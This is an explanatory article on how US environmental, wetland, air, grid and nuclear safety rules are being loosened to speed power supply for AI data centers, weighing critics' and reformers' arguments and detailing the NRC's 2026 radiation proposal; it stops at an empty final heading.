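# Loosening environmental, nuclear and grid safety rules to speed up AI infrastructure

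## The safety rules that apply to data centers and their power supply

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers. Data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems use so much electricity that developers often have to plan a power plant along with the servers. Data centers and their power plants are subject to safety rules on environmental review, wetlands, air pollution, nuclear reactors and the electric grid. Most of these rules are decades older than the AI industry. Since 2025 the United States government has changed many of them to speed up construction, often citing a race for AI, and Britain and the European Union have made similar changes. People disagree about whether the changes weakened protections or only reduced procedure.

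Each of these rules belongs to an adjacent safety regime, meaning a body of rules for something AI depends on, such as power, land, air or water. None of them limits what an AI system may do. An AI-specific safety rule is a law, regulation or company commitment that aims to limit harm from AI systems themselves.

### Why electricity and time limit AI companies

AI companies can finance and build data centers faster than utilities can supply them with power. The insurance broker Howden estimates that data center power demand is growing 19% a year, while the grid is growing 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Data centers now use roughly 4.5% of US electricity (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects that share to reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3% (*United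 States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026).

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected 950 TWh for 2030 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. By November 2026 its figure under governments' stated policies was roughly 1,000 TWh, Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). These forecasts don't fit very well with the Berkeley estimate of 649 TWh in 2030 for the United States alone, which would be about two thirds of the IEA's world total. Demand is clearly rising fast, but any rule change justified by a particular number for 2030 relies on a forecast with a wide margin of error.

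Companies typically ask for power within two years, according to an insurance executive cited in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) found that a typical US power plant that came online in 2024 had taken 55 months from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. For plants that started in 2025, the median was about five years. The wait may have peaked. *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) put the median at 4.8 years for the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. These waiting times are for power plants that supply the grid. Data centers go through a separate process to draw power from it, though they also depend on the new plants getting connected.

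A developer who gives up on the grid and orders gas turbines also faces a long wait. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). A Mitsubishi Power executive said delivery took five years across the industry, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Siemens Energy's wait was somewhat shorter. S&P Global reported that the company had sold its capacity until fiscal 2028 and that its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. The lead time for a complete combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to make more power, rose from three and a half years in 2023 to five in 2025, according to BloombergNEF data cited in Oil & Gas 360 (2026).

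Reactors take even longer. The owners of Vogtle 3 and 4, two large reactors in Georgia, applied for their license in 2008 and received it in 2012. Unit 3 entered commercial service in 2023 and Unit 4 in 2024. Licensing took about four years, and construction took most of the remaining time. Developers of small reactors hope to finish much faster, partly by building them in factories.

So safety rules account for only some of the delay. Waiving a permit can't shorten the wait for a turbine, and the IEA doubted that on-site gas was necessarily a faster way to power data centers at scale.

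### The approvals for one imagined campus

A hypothetical developer wants to build a 500-megawatt data center on private farmland in the United States. At full load, it would use about as much power as 375,000 homes. The developer plans to run the data center on an on-site gas plant at first, connect to the public grid when the utility is ready, and add a nuclear reactor in the 2030s.

*Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) explains that most data centers stand on private land, so developers need permission from state and local authorities, not federal agencies. They start with the county board, which decides whether to rezone farmland for the project, usually after a public hearing. The board can approve the rezoning, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Zoning protects neighbors from noise, traffic and industrial buildings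 too close to their homes.

The state's public utility commission, which regulates electricity companies and their prices, also oversees the terms on which a utility serves a customer of this size. In many states, a large new power plant needs its approval. The commission guards mostly against financial harm. If a utility builds lines and generators for a campus that never opens, other customers may have to pay for them. For this reason, utilities now ask developers for more money in advance, according to Osmonbekov.

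Suppose the turbine yard would cover six acres of wetland. Wetlands hold floodwater, filter pollution and shelter wildlife, and section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill any wetland the act covers. The Corps has general permits for small fills that involve little individual review, but filling six acres would normally require an individual permit. Under section 401, the state must also certify that the project will meet the state's water quality standards. A federal permitting law of December 2026 scales back that state power.

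The Corps permit is a federal decision, and it brings in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they approve a project. Without the wetland, and without federal land, federal money or a reactor, the campus might never have a NEPA review at all. Where the act does apply, the depth of the study varies:

- A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has decided in advance need no individual study.
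- An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects are likely to be significant.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study, for projects with significant effects. It has to compare the project with alternatives.

In 2023, Congress set page and time limits for federal environmental reviews, including two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. Even a full statement may cover only part of a site, because the Army Corps of Engineers examines the effects of its own permit.

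The developer also needs an air permit before construction starts. A state environmental agency usually issues it, under a program that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles that aggravate asthma and heart disease. A large plant in an area with clean air has to use the best available pollution controls, and the developer has to show with computer modeling that the exhaust won't make the local air violate national standards. The requirements are stricter where the air already fails those standards. The plant also has to be larger than the campus's 500-megawatt demand. The IEA found that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves, which is about 650 to 850 megawatts for this campus.

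If the campus ran only on its own plant, an arrangement called islanded power, it would not need a grid connection. Most data centers prefer to connect. The utility or the regional grid operator then studies whether the lines and power plants can carry the new load, and what upgrades they need. Engineers call a customer of this size a large load, because it can disturb the grid when it connects or disconnects. Demand from AI data centers can also swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. The rules guard against overloaded equipment and blackouts. Blackouts may not be the most immediate result of a power shortage, because utilities generally don't connect customers they cannot reliably serve. The grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov that data centers may instead wait years, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is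 short of power.

Authority over that connection is partly in dispute. States regulate retail electricity service, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. The Department of Energy (DOE) argued in October 2025 that FERC also has authority over large loads that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. Authority is less clear still when a data center connects on a power plant's side of the grid connection point, an arrangement called co-location. Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* describes simultaneous roles for local, state and federal bodies.

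Like any commercial reactor, the reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff check the design, the site, the emergency plans and the operator's competence. Because the license is a federal decision, it requires another NEPA study. People the plant could affect can ask for a hearing. These requirements address the risk of a release of radioactive material and the small doses that workers and neighbors receive in normal operation. NRC policy on small doses has long been based on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk, and on the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limit.

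A state cannot reject the reactor on safety grounds, because federal law displaces, or preempts, state law on radiation safety. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that a state may still block a nuclear plant for economic reasons. The reactor would also have to go through utility commission proceedings, water certification and zoning, like the rest of the campus. But those local processes were not designed to assess nuclear safety, as Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* points out, so a county board is unlikely to find a flaw that the federal review misses.

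### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Department of Energy can instead approve some reactors under its own safety orders, in which case the developer needs no NRC license. The controversy over this route, called DOE authorization, goes back to the 1970s.

Until then a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to the NRC's own history, a growing number of critics during the 1960s charged that the commission's rules were too lax on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. Many of them saw the double mandate as a conflict of interest, since an agency whose success depended on getting reactors built had a reason to regulate them leniently. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

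President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. According to a history by Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy (DOE), the act split the old commission into the NRC, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration. Both agencies began work on January 19, 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the new DOE in 1977.

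The department that now authorizes reactors therefore descends from the half of the old commission that did not regulate the industry. Just Security argues that moving licensing authority to it risks recreating the conflict that Congress tried to fix. Both sides of the nuclear debate once thought that separating regulation from the commission's other work was worth reorganizing the government, though this history doesn't prove that the department's reviews are weak.

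### Limits on harm and rules about decisions

The approvals above contain two kinds of rule, and most regimes have both. Substantive limits cap a harm directly, such as a maximum radiation dose or a limit on the pounds of nitrogen oxides emitted per hour. Procedural safeguards govern how an authority reaches its decision, through a review, a hearing, public comment or a right to sue.

| Regime | Substantive limit | Procedural safeguard |
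|---|---|---|
| Environmental review (NEPA) | None | Study before a federal decision; lawsuits over a missing or inadequate study |
| Wetlands | No fill where a practicable, less damaging alternative exists | Public notice; state certification |
| Air pollution | Emission rates in the permit; national air quality standards | Permit before construction; public comment on the draft |
| Reactors | Maximum radiation doses; design requirements | NRC staff review; hearing |
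| Grid | Standards for voltage, frequency and equipment loading | Study before connection |
| Zoning | Noise limits; minimum distance from homes | Public hearing; vote of the county board |

NEPA is the clearest case of a purely procedural rule. The Supreme Court has held that an agency that properly studies a project's environmental damage may still approve it. Defenders of faster reviews can therefore fairly point out that cutting a NEPA review does not legalize more pollution. But limits on pollution depend on procedure to work. Suppose the developer's air model leaves out a third of the turbines. If the state drops the comment period, the emission standard is unchanged, but the neighbor who would have counted the turbines never sees the draft.

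Some rules are hard to classify because they don't set a numerical limit themselves. One is ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable." Another is the requirement to use the best available pollution controls, which has no number until an official decides what it means for a particular plant. An agency can loosen such requirements considerably without changing any published limit.

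### How governments change the rules

The tools for changing a rule differ in legal force and in how easily a later government can undo them. Guidance, an agency's statement of how it reads its own rules, is the weakest. An agency can issue it without public comment, and it does not have the force of law, though companies rely on it heavily. In the summer of 2026 the EPA used guidance to exempt islanded power plants (those not connected to the grid) from certain acid rain rules.

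An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can set deadlines and priorities, and several of the changes since 2025 began with one. It cannot repeal a statute, and agencies must still follow the normal procedure to rewrite a regulation. The next president can revoke it in a day. Internal orders, which an agency issues to its own staff and contractors, have more practical effect because contracts can make them binding. The DOE's reactor safety orders are internal orders. The department can change them out of public view, and Just Security cites reports that it revised many of them in secret.

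A regulation made with public comment is much more durable. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. The process often takes more than a year. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary, but a later administration generally has to go through the same steps to repeal it. A statute is the most durable, since only Congress can amend or repeal it.

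The dispute over grid connections shows that the ranking is rough. In October 2025 the DOE asked FERC for a general regulation on large loads, with principles for facilities of 20 megawatts or more. The request drew over 3,500 pages of comments, according to the law firm White & Case. In June 2026 FERC instead issued separate orders to the regional grid operators it already regulated. The law firm Willkie, in *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), judged that this narrower approach would hold up better if states challenged it in court.

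## Two opposing views of why the rules are changing

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another directed the Department of Energy to approve test reactors itself. A third required reactors at a military base and on the department's own land, where they would power AI data centers. The fourth set targets for the industry, including having ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

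Critics think AI companies' rush to get electricity is weakening protections that took decades to build. Supporters of the changes think the rules needed fixing long before anyone worried about powering AI, and that regulators can fix them without making people less safe. The two sides make similar arguments about environmental review.

### The case that AI urgency is eroding protection

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this view. It is a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. AI companies have asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large conventional reactor produces about one gigawatt, and nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. Small modular reactors are supposed to be quicker, but only a handful operate worldwide, and the first plant of a new design usually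 runs late because engineers keep finding problems. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that nobody can safely build the reactors by the dates the companies want.

If construction can't go much faster, the companies will press for faster licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf quote a Microsoft presentation that calls licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new nuclear projects. They think the government has passed this pressure on to the regulator. In February 2025 Trump gave the White House budget office oversight of rulemaking at independent agencies, including the NRC. The 18-month deadline followed in May and applies even to designs with no safety record. Trump also told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, although he had just ordered both to get reactors built. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that, under this pressure, the NRC will cut corners in its safety reviews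 to meet the deadline.

Their next concern is the two principles behind radiation protection, the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and ALARA, which Trump told the NRC to reconsider. Guerra and Khlaaf concede that the evidence of harm is weak or inconclusive below about 100 millisieverts, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in thirty years, and that some researchers think the body repairs the damage. But the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation and other international bodies have weighed the same evidence and kept LNT, because the rival models are supported by even less human data. Guerra and Khlaaf object to discarding a standard without a tested replacement. They say that if some operators pursue ever smaller doses regardless of expense, regulators should correct that practice without abandoning ALARA.

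This matters for accidents as well as for normal operation. Regulators judge reactors partly by probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation in three stages:

1. How likely is damage to the reactor core?
2. How likely is it that radiation then escapes from the containment building?
3. How many people would fall ill or die from the radiation that escapes?

The third stage depends on an assumption about how much harm a given dose does. If regulators assume less harm per dose, they will predict less harm from the same accident, and an extra barrier or backup pump becomes harder to justify. Guerra and Khlaaf expect a weaker radiation model to lead to less rigorous designs. This is probably the most important step in their argument, because designs could become less rigorous without a change to any published dose limit. The size of the effect would depend on how many of the predicted deaths come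 from small doses spread over large populations, because the dispute over LNT concerns only small doses.

Guerra and Khlaaf also see a conflict of interest, because AI companies and their executives are investing in the startups they expect to supply their power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed the reactor company Oklo. The NRC seldom rejects a license application, but it denied Oklo's first in 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information. Oklo has since joined the Energy Department's pilot program and may not need an NRC license for its reactor. Several of these startups have never operated a reactor, and Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that they have built the habits of checking and reporting that engineers call a safety culture. They have a related objection to drafting license documents with AI. An operator is supposed to understand its own plant's risks by working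 through the safety case, and it learns less if a language model writes the case, even if the model makes no mistakes.

Guerra and Khlaaf's argument rests on a moral claim about who benefits. Chauncey Starr, a founder of risk analysis, argued in 1969 that the risk a society will accept depends on what it gets in return. Guerra and Khlaaf think the public accepted the risks of nuclear power in exchange for low-carbon electricity for millions of homes. When a reactor serves only a data center, the neighbors bear the risk but don't get the electricity. They might still gain from the AI, but Guerra and Khlaaf consider those gains unproven. Readers who expect more from AI will find this part of the argument weaker.

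The report ends by warning supporters of nuclear power that the industry's good safety record comes from the practices now being revised. It adds that one serious accident could permanently turn the public against nuclear energy and take away a tool against climate change. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, expected some of that damage even without an accident, predicting that political interference would "crater" public confidence (Behr, 2025, *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*). The AI Now Institute later turned the report's argument into a policy demand in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*.

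### The risk multiplier and the ratchet

A 2026 Just Security article makes a broader argument, describing oversight being loosened at once in AI development, nuclear power and environmental review. The article grants that each change "can be defended as reform" on its own, but warns that the three regimes were supposed to back each other up, so loosening all of them turns a shared constraint into a "risk multiplier."

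The article doesn't calculate a multiplier, but invented numbers show how one could work. Suppose two independent reviews each miss 10% of serious faults, so that together they miss 1%. If both are rushed and each misses 30%, together they miss 9%. Tripling each review's miss rate makes the combined rate nine times higher. This applies only to faults that either review could catch. An environmental study and a reactor safety review mostly cover different faults, so the real multiplier is probably much smaller.

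Just Security's own examples are more about gaps between the regimes. If the reactor on the imagined campus were one of fifty around the country, each might get a narrow study of its own site or be excluded from study, and nobody would add up the water use, warm discharges and spent fuel of all fifty. Liability has a similar gap. If a contractor ran the reactor under Energy Department authority, the federal government would cover the contractor's liability for an accident. But the AI company that rented the land and used the power would fall outside the federal nuclear liability system, and courts would have to decide its share afterwards. So the company with the most to gain from speed might not know what an accident would cost it. The article compares this future to Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators gradually let Boeing certify its own work, with fatal results.

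The article's most distinctive prediction is that shrinking the federal reviews won't deliver the promised speed. A reactor will still need state and local approvals, which will take time, and some of the decisions will end up in court. Officials will then blame whichever reviews are left. The article calls this a "deregulatory ratchet," in which every independent review that still slows a project becomes the next one to remove.

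The long waits for turbines and the years of reactor construction make this more plausible. If reviews cause only part of the delay, cutting them will often save less time than hoped. Congress has also just limited the states' power over water certification, as we would expect from a ratchet. But a sensible government removing unnecessary reviews one by one would look much the same from outside. One way to tell the two apart is whether officials check that each cut saved time and did no harm before making the next.

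Just Security accepts parts of the opposing case. It wants carbon-free power quickly, thinks environmental assessments need to move faster, and concedes that critics may be partly right that slow rules will make the United States lose its lead over China. But it argues that China builds quickly because it lacks public participation, independent regulators and judicial review, and that Americans shouldn't want to compete by giving those up. It adds that hasty deregulation can provoke lawsuits and a public backlash that ultimately slow projects down.

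### The case that reform was overdue

Supporters of the changes point to how few reactors the United States has built. Only two have begun construction and entered commercial operation since 1978, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The White House blames an "overly risk-averse culture" at the NRC and criticizes the agency for requiring plants to cut their radiation below natural levels. The administration wants to raise nuclear capacity from around 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and it has told the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with the risks.

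That instruction has a basis in the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, after years of frustration over how slowly the NRC was preparing for new reactor types. The act requires nuclear regulation to be efficient and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Trump quoted this passage in his order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. On this view, the president was telling the NRC to carry out what Congress had already decided.

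The best argument for the reforms is that delay also kills people. Stein, Jiang and colleagues write in *Can Trump Expedite a Nuclear Renaissance?* that regulation "should not be one-sided" and should compare nuclear power with the energy sources that would replace it. They work at the Breakthrough Institute, a research center that favors growth and technology, and estimate that nuclear energy helps the United States avoid thousands of pollution deaths a year. At the imagined campus, if licensing delays the reactor by two years, the gas turbines run for two more years and the neighbors breathe the exhaust. A reactor safety review counts the reactor's radiation but not the turbines' nitrogen oxides, so a decision that looks cautious to the NRC may leave the neighbors worse off.

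This argument holds only if licensing is what delays the reactor and the reactor replaces a dirtier source of power. The second condition may not hold at a data center. If the data center would never open without the reactor, the reactor replaces nothing, and its neighbors take on a new risk without getting cleaner air.

Ho Nieh, who became chairman of the NRC in January 2026, argues that poorly targeted rules can also waste effort that should go to safety. In a March 2026 speech at the *38th Annual Regulatory Information Conference*, Nieh (2026) recalled touring a plant as a new inspector. A senior colleague told him that the NRC cared about some violations, while others didn't need much of its time. He concluded that a regulator decides where plant operators spend their time and should direct them to what matters for safety. He calls the new NRC an "enabling" regulator and insists that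 it is "not a rubber stamp." He says enabling means matching the rules to actual risks and dropping constraints that no longer improve safety.

Nieh also thinks that vague rules are bad for safety. In his opinion piece *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, he defended the NRC's plan to remove ALARA from its regulations. He wrote that dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same, and that engineers would get definite thresholds instead of an open-ended duty to keep reducing exposure. They could then design to a standard they know in advance. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs*, Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade group, similarly argued that faster reviews can be better reviews because they keep attention on the items most important for protecting people.

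Adam Stein, the Breakthrough Institute's director of nuclear energy innovation, makes a more careful argument about radiation than the White House, which calls the existing models flawed. In *Reconsideration of LNT and ALARA*, Stein (2025) told the NRC that no other model is more certain than LNT and that it should stay, but he wants regulators to use it differently. ALARA rests on two assumptions, that every reduction in dose improves safety and that reducing doses does not deprive society of other benefits. Stein regards the first as a policy choice that science cannot settle, and he thinks the NRC has never properly tested the second. He proposes setting a dose low enough that nobody has to reduce it further.

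Stein agrees with Guerra and Khlaaf about the best available model of radiation risk, but they disagree about what to do while the science is uncertain. Guerra and Khlaaf would keep the cautious rule until someone has a tested alternative. Stein expects the research to take decades more and doesn't want regulators to wait for it, because how much risk to accept is a value judgment whatever the research finds. He thinks Congress should make that judgment and largely did in 1990, when it wrote standards for acceptable risk into the Clean Air Act. Because this disagreement is about values, better data on small doses might not end it.

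Many of the people who want to reform environmental review are Democrats or work in clean energy. They argue that opponents use NEPA lawsuits to stop wind farms and transmission lines as well as pipelines, according to Inside Climate News' *SPEED Act Passes in House Despite Changes That Threaten Clean Power Projects*. Levitt (2025), in *Breakthrough Institute Statement on the Final Passage of the SPEED Act*, called the result a "litigation and delay machine." The SPEED Act, a bill to shorten reviews, had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. It passed the House in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025).

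Most of the Democrats who opposed that bill agreed that the existing process had become unwieldy, but said the bill missed the real causes of delay and cut the public out. WTOP's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* (2025) quotes Jared Huffman, the top Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, warning that weaker review would bring more mistakes and litigation. Others turned against the bill because Republicans had removed a provision that would have protected existing permits, including those for offshore wind.

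In September 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators agreed on their own permitting bill. Democrat Martin Heinrich said it would put more energy on the grid and make data centers pay for the upgrades they need (Daly, 2026, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*). Congress sent permitting legislation to the president at the start of December (White House, 2026, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*). For these Democrats, AI was one of several reasons, and cleaner power was at least as important.

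The reformers also have doubts about the nuclear orders. Stein told Behr that "the orders do not undermine safety," but Stein and colleagues warned that the orders threatened the NRC's independence, staff and resources. They thought a complete set of new regulations written in 18 months would probably be too rushed to last a generation, since the NRC had already spent six years on a single new licensing rule. They also feared that a reorganization would drive away the agency's best people and slow licensing.

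Others question whether regulation was the main obstacle. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, found the aims of the NRC order "largely worthy," but its *Addressing Symptoms, Not the System* (2025) argues that high capital costs are the main reason the country lacks hundreds of new plants. Nieh himself blames the failure of the last nuclear revival, in the 2000s, on fracking, the financial crisis and the Fukushima accident, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump's nuclear renaissance* (2026). None of the three is a safety rule, although Fukushima led to new ones. If ITIF is right, licensing reform may be worth doing and still produce few reactors, and that disappointment could strengthen the ratchet argument.

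### Where the two views part

The most concrete disagreement is over whether the changes loosen limits or only procedures. Nieh is right that the main dose limits would stay the same, but the same proposal would raise the limits on doses from a plant's effluents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of the NRC, expects workers and the public to receive more radiation once the duty to minimize doses is gone, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026). He could be right even if the main limits stay the same, because the doses people actually get can rise without exceeding them.

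Outsiders also can't always see what the standard is. The NRC publishes its policies for comment, so anyone can find out what it considers an acceptable risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the Energy and Defense Departments' standards have not had the same public scrutiny, even if their methods are similar.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI caused the changes or only provided an opportunity to make them. The ADVANCE Act supports the second view, as does Nieh's comment that people had discussed the contents of the new rules "for a very, very long time." The White House fact sheet on the NRC order also doesn't mention AI. Evidence for the first view includes the order on the nuclear industrial base, which refers to a global race to dominate AI, and the national security order, which covers data centers directly. Nieh also named AI first among the reasons for rising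 electricity demand in his March speech.

The direction of reform and its pace may have different explanations. Congress had already chosen the direction in 2024, but it had not asked for a wholesale rewrite in 18 months or for reactors to power AI facilities within 30 months. Those deadlines are the part of the program that AI urgency can best explain, and Stein and his colleagues thought the 18-month one was probably too rushed. Even this pressure has limits, because the new rules were due in November 2026 and Nieh said in September that the work would continue "well into next year," according to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*.

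If the critics turn out to be right, some of the damage would be hard to undo. A later president can revoke an executive order, and a later commission can restore ALARA, but it would be much harder to rebuild a staff of experienced reviewers or change the design of a reactor that is already running. Guerra and Khlaaf think public trust might never recover. Reformers can answer that delay also has irreversible effects, since nobody can take back the carbon dioxide a gas plant emitted while a reactor waited for its license. Both sides are partly right, so it is important to know which changes a future government could easily reverse.

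Finally, the two views differ on whether the same arguments apply to AI rules. Just Security treats AI oversight as part of the same campaign, with the same companies benefiting and the same appeal to competition with China. The reformers' case depends heavily on decades of experience operating reactors, which regulators can use to identify excessive precautions. Advanced AI has no comparable record, so someone could accept every argument for loosening the nuclear rules and still oppose loosening the rules for AI, or conclude that the infrastructure cases are weak evidence about AI rules either way.

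## Radiation and licensing rules at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC is rewriting most of its rules based on decades of operating experience, which is the reformers' best evidence. The agency has started several dozen rulemakings since May 2025, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). Most of the rules it has finished change procedure, but its main proposal on radiation would go further. It would keep the general dose limits, raise several other safety numbers, and end operators' duty to keep doses as far below the limits as they reasonably can.

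### What Executive Order 14300 asked for

Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that utilities later completed. In Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order on reforming the NRC, Trump blamed the shortage of new reactors since then on the agency's hourly fees, which he said reward slow reviews, and on its habit of guarding against remote risks without considering how the precautions harm the country. The order mentions AI once, alongside quantum computing, as an example of an industry that reactors could power.

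The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an old one may keep running. The deadlines pause only if the applicant is at fault, and a fixed cap limits the fees the NRC can collect. If reviewers find a possible flaw in a cooling system in month 16, they can't take another half year to study it unless the applicant is to blame. The NRC can still refuse the license, as it refused Oklo's in 2022, but the deadline limits how long it can spend resolving doubts.

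The ADVANCE Act had already set a 25-month deadline, but only for applications involving familiar designs at existing nuclear sites. Trump set a shorter deadline for every type of reactor, including types that nobody has run commercially.

He also told the NRC to cut its overall staff, though the licensing teams could grow, and to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the legal minimum. In reviewing LNT and ALARA, the agency had to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed numbers in place of a judgment about what is reasonable.

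### The July 2026 radiation proposal

The NRC released its answer on radiation on July 1, 2026, and cited global competition in energy-intensive technologies like AI as one reason for urgency. In August, Nieh attributed the reforms to urgent demand for electricity from AI, data centers and industry, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The idea of abandoning LNT and ALARA is older than the AI boom. Petitioners asked the NRC to do so in 2015, and it refused in 2021.

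The NRC declined to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which Trump had called flawed, because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. It also concluded that the science doesn't support a fixed threshold below which radiation doesn't cause cancer. One analysis it cited suggests that such a threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers.

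The proposal would narrow how the NRC uses the linear no-threshold model. The NRC would still use the model's straight line between dose and risk to help justify its dose limits, but would no longer treat the lack of a safe threshold as a reason to keep cutting doses that are already small.

ALARA would disappear from nearly all of the regulations. In 2021 the NRC defended it because it requires only reasonable measures. The agency still interprets ALARA this way, but now says that in practice operators are expected to make any reduction they can, whatever the benefit. Some health physicists agree. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective gear to avoid a small dose. The gear slows the worker down, and the heat stress may do more harm than the radiation (McDermott 2026,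 *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*).

In place of ALARA, the NRC proposes a "graded approach," in which an operator has to do more as expected doses rise. For workers, the agency gives these examples:

- Above 1 millisievert a year, the operator has to train the worker in radiation safety.
- Above 5 millisieverts, it has to monitor that worker's dose individually.
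- Above 50 millisieverts, the annual limit, it has to use a special procedure for exceeding the limit.

These requirements already exist, except for a new, easier version of the special procedure. The bigger change is to how operators decide whether to do more than the minimum. Guidance that the NRC plans to issue after the final rule would let them compare a precaution's cost with a standard price, such as $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem, or 10 millisieverts, received by one person.

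Suppose a shield would spare ten workers one rem each. By this standard, it is worth $52,000. The operator would have good reason to install the shield if it costs $40,000, but could leave it out if it costs $80,000, as long as the workers' doses stay within the limits.

At the usual estimate of cancer risk per rem, the NRC's price for avoiding radiation exposure comes to about $10 million for each death avoided. That is close to what other US agencies use, so the price isn't obviously too low. But the NRC says that nuclear companies generally spend well above its figure to avoid a given dose. If they followed the new standard, they would drop some of their current precautions.

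### The numbers that would change

The NRC (2026) announced that existing dose limits would stay, but its proposal would loosen several related numbers. Citing three people familiar with a draft, Camacho (2026) had reported in March that it would relax some maximum doses (*NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*).

| Rule | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 millisieverts a year | The same, but up to 100 in one year if the five-year total stays within 250 |
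| Public | 1 millisievert a year | The same, but any operator may apply for a higher limit |
| Radioactive emissions | 0.1 millisievert a year to the most exposed neighbor | 0.25, or more if reductions cost too much, but less than 1 |
| Predicted dose from certain accidents | 25 or 63 millisieverts | 100 millisieverts |

The change for workers is smaller than it looks, because since 1991 operators have been able to let a worker receive up to 100 millisieverts in a year under a procedure for exceptional cases. None has used it, and the NRC thinks the paperwork deterred them. The new procedure would require five years of a worker's dose records instead of a lifetime's. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told the American Nuclear Society that she didn't see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure.

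According to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, the proposal would still forbid public doses above 1 millisievert, but it would let any operator apply for an exception and would remove the current 5-millisievert ceiling on such requests. Operators would have to show why they need the exception and how they would still protect people. The NRC expects to approve few exceptions that affect large populations.

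The accident criterion gets less attention, although it may matter more for how engineers design reactors. Designers must show that a plant can handle certain accidents without exposing people near the site to more than a set dose. The NRC has set lower doses for accidents it considers more likely. It now wants to use 100 millisieverts for these, while keeping 250 for the worst case. If the predicted dose from one of the more likely accidents is 80 millisieverts without a filter and 20 with it, a designer might no longer need the filter to meet the criterion. Guerra and Khlaaf predicted this kind of effect, though they expected it to come from a weaker model of radiation risk. The NRC would instead keep LNT and change a table in its guidance.

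### What the doses mean

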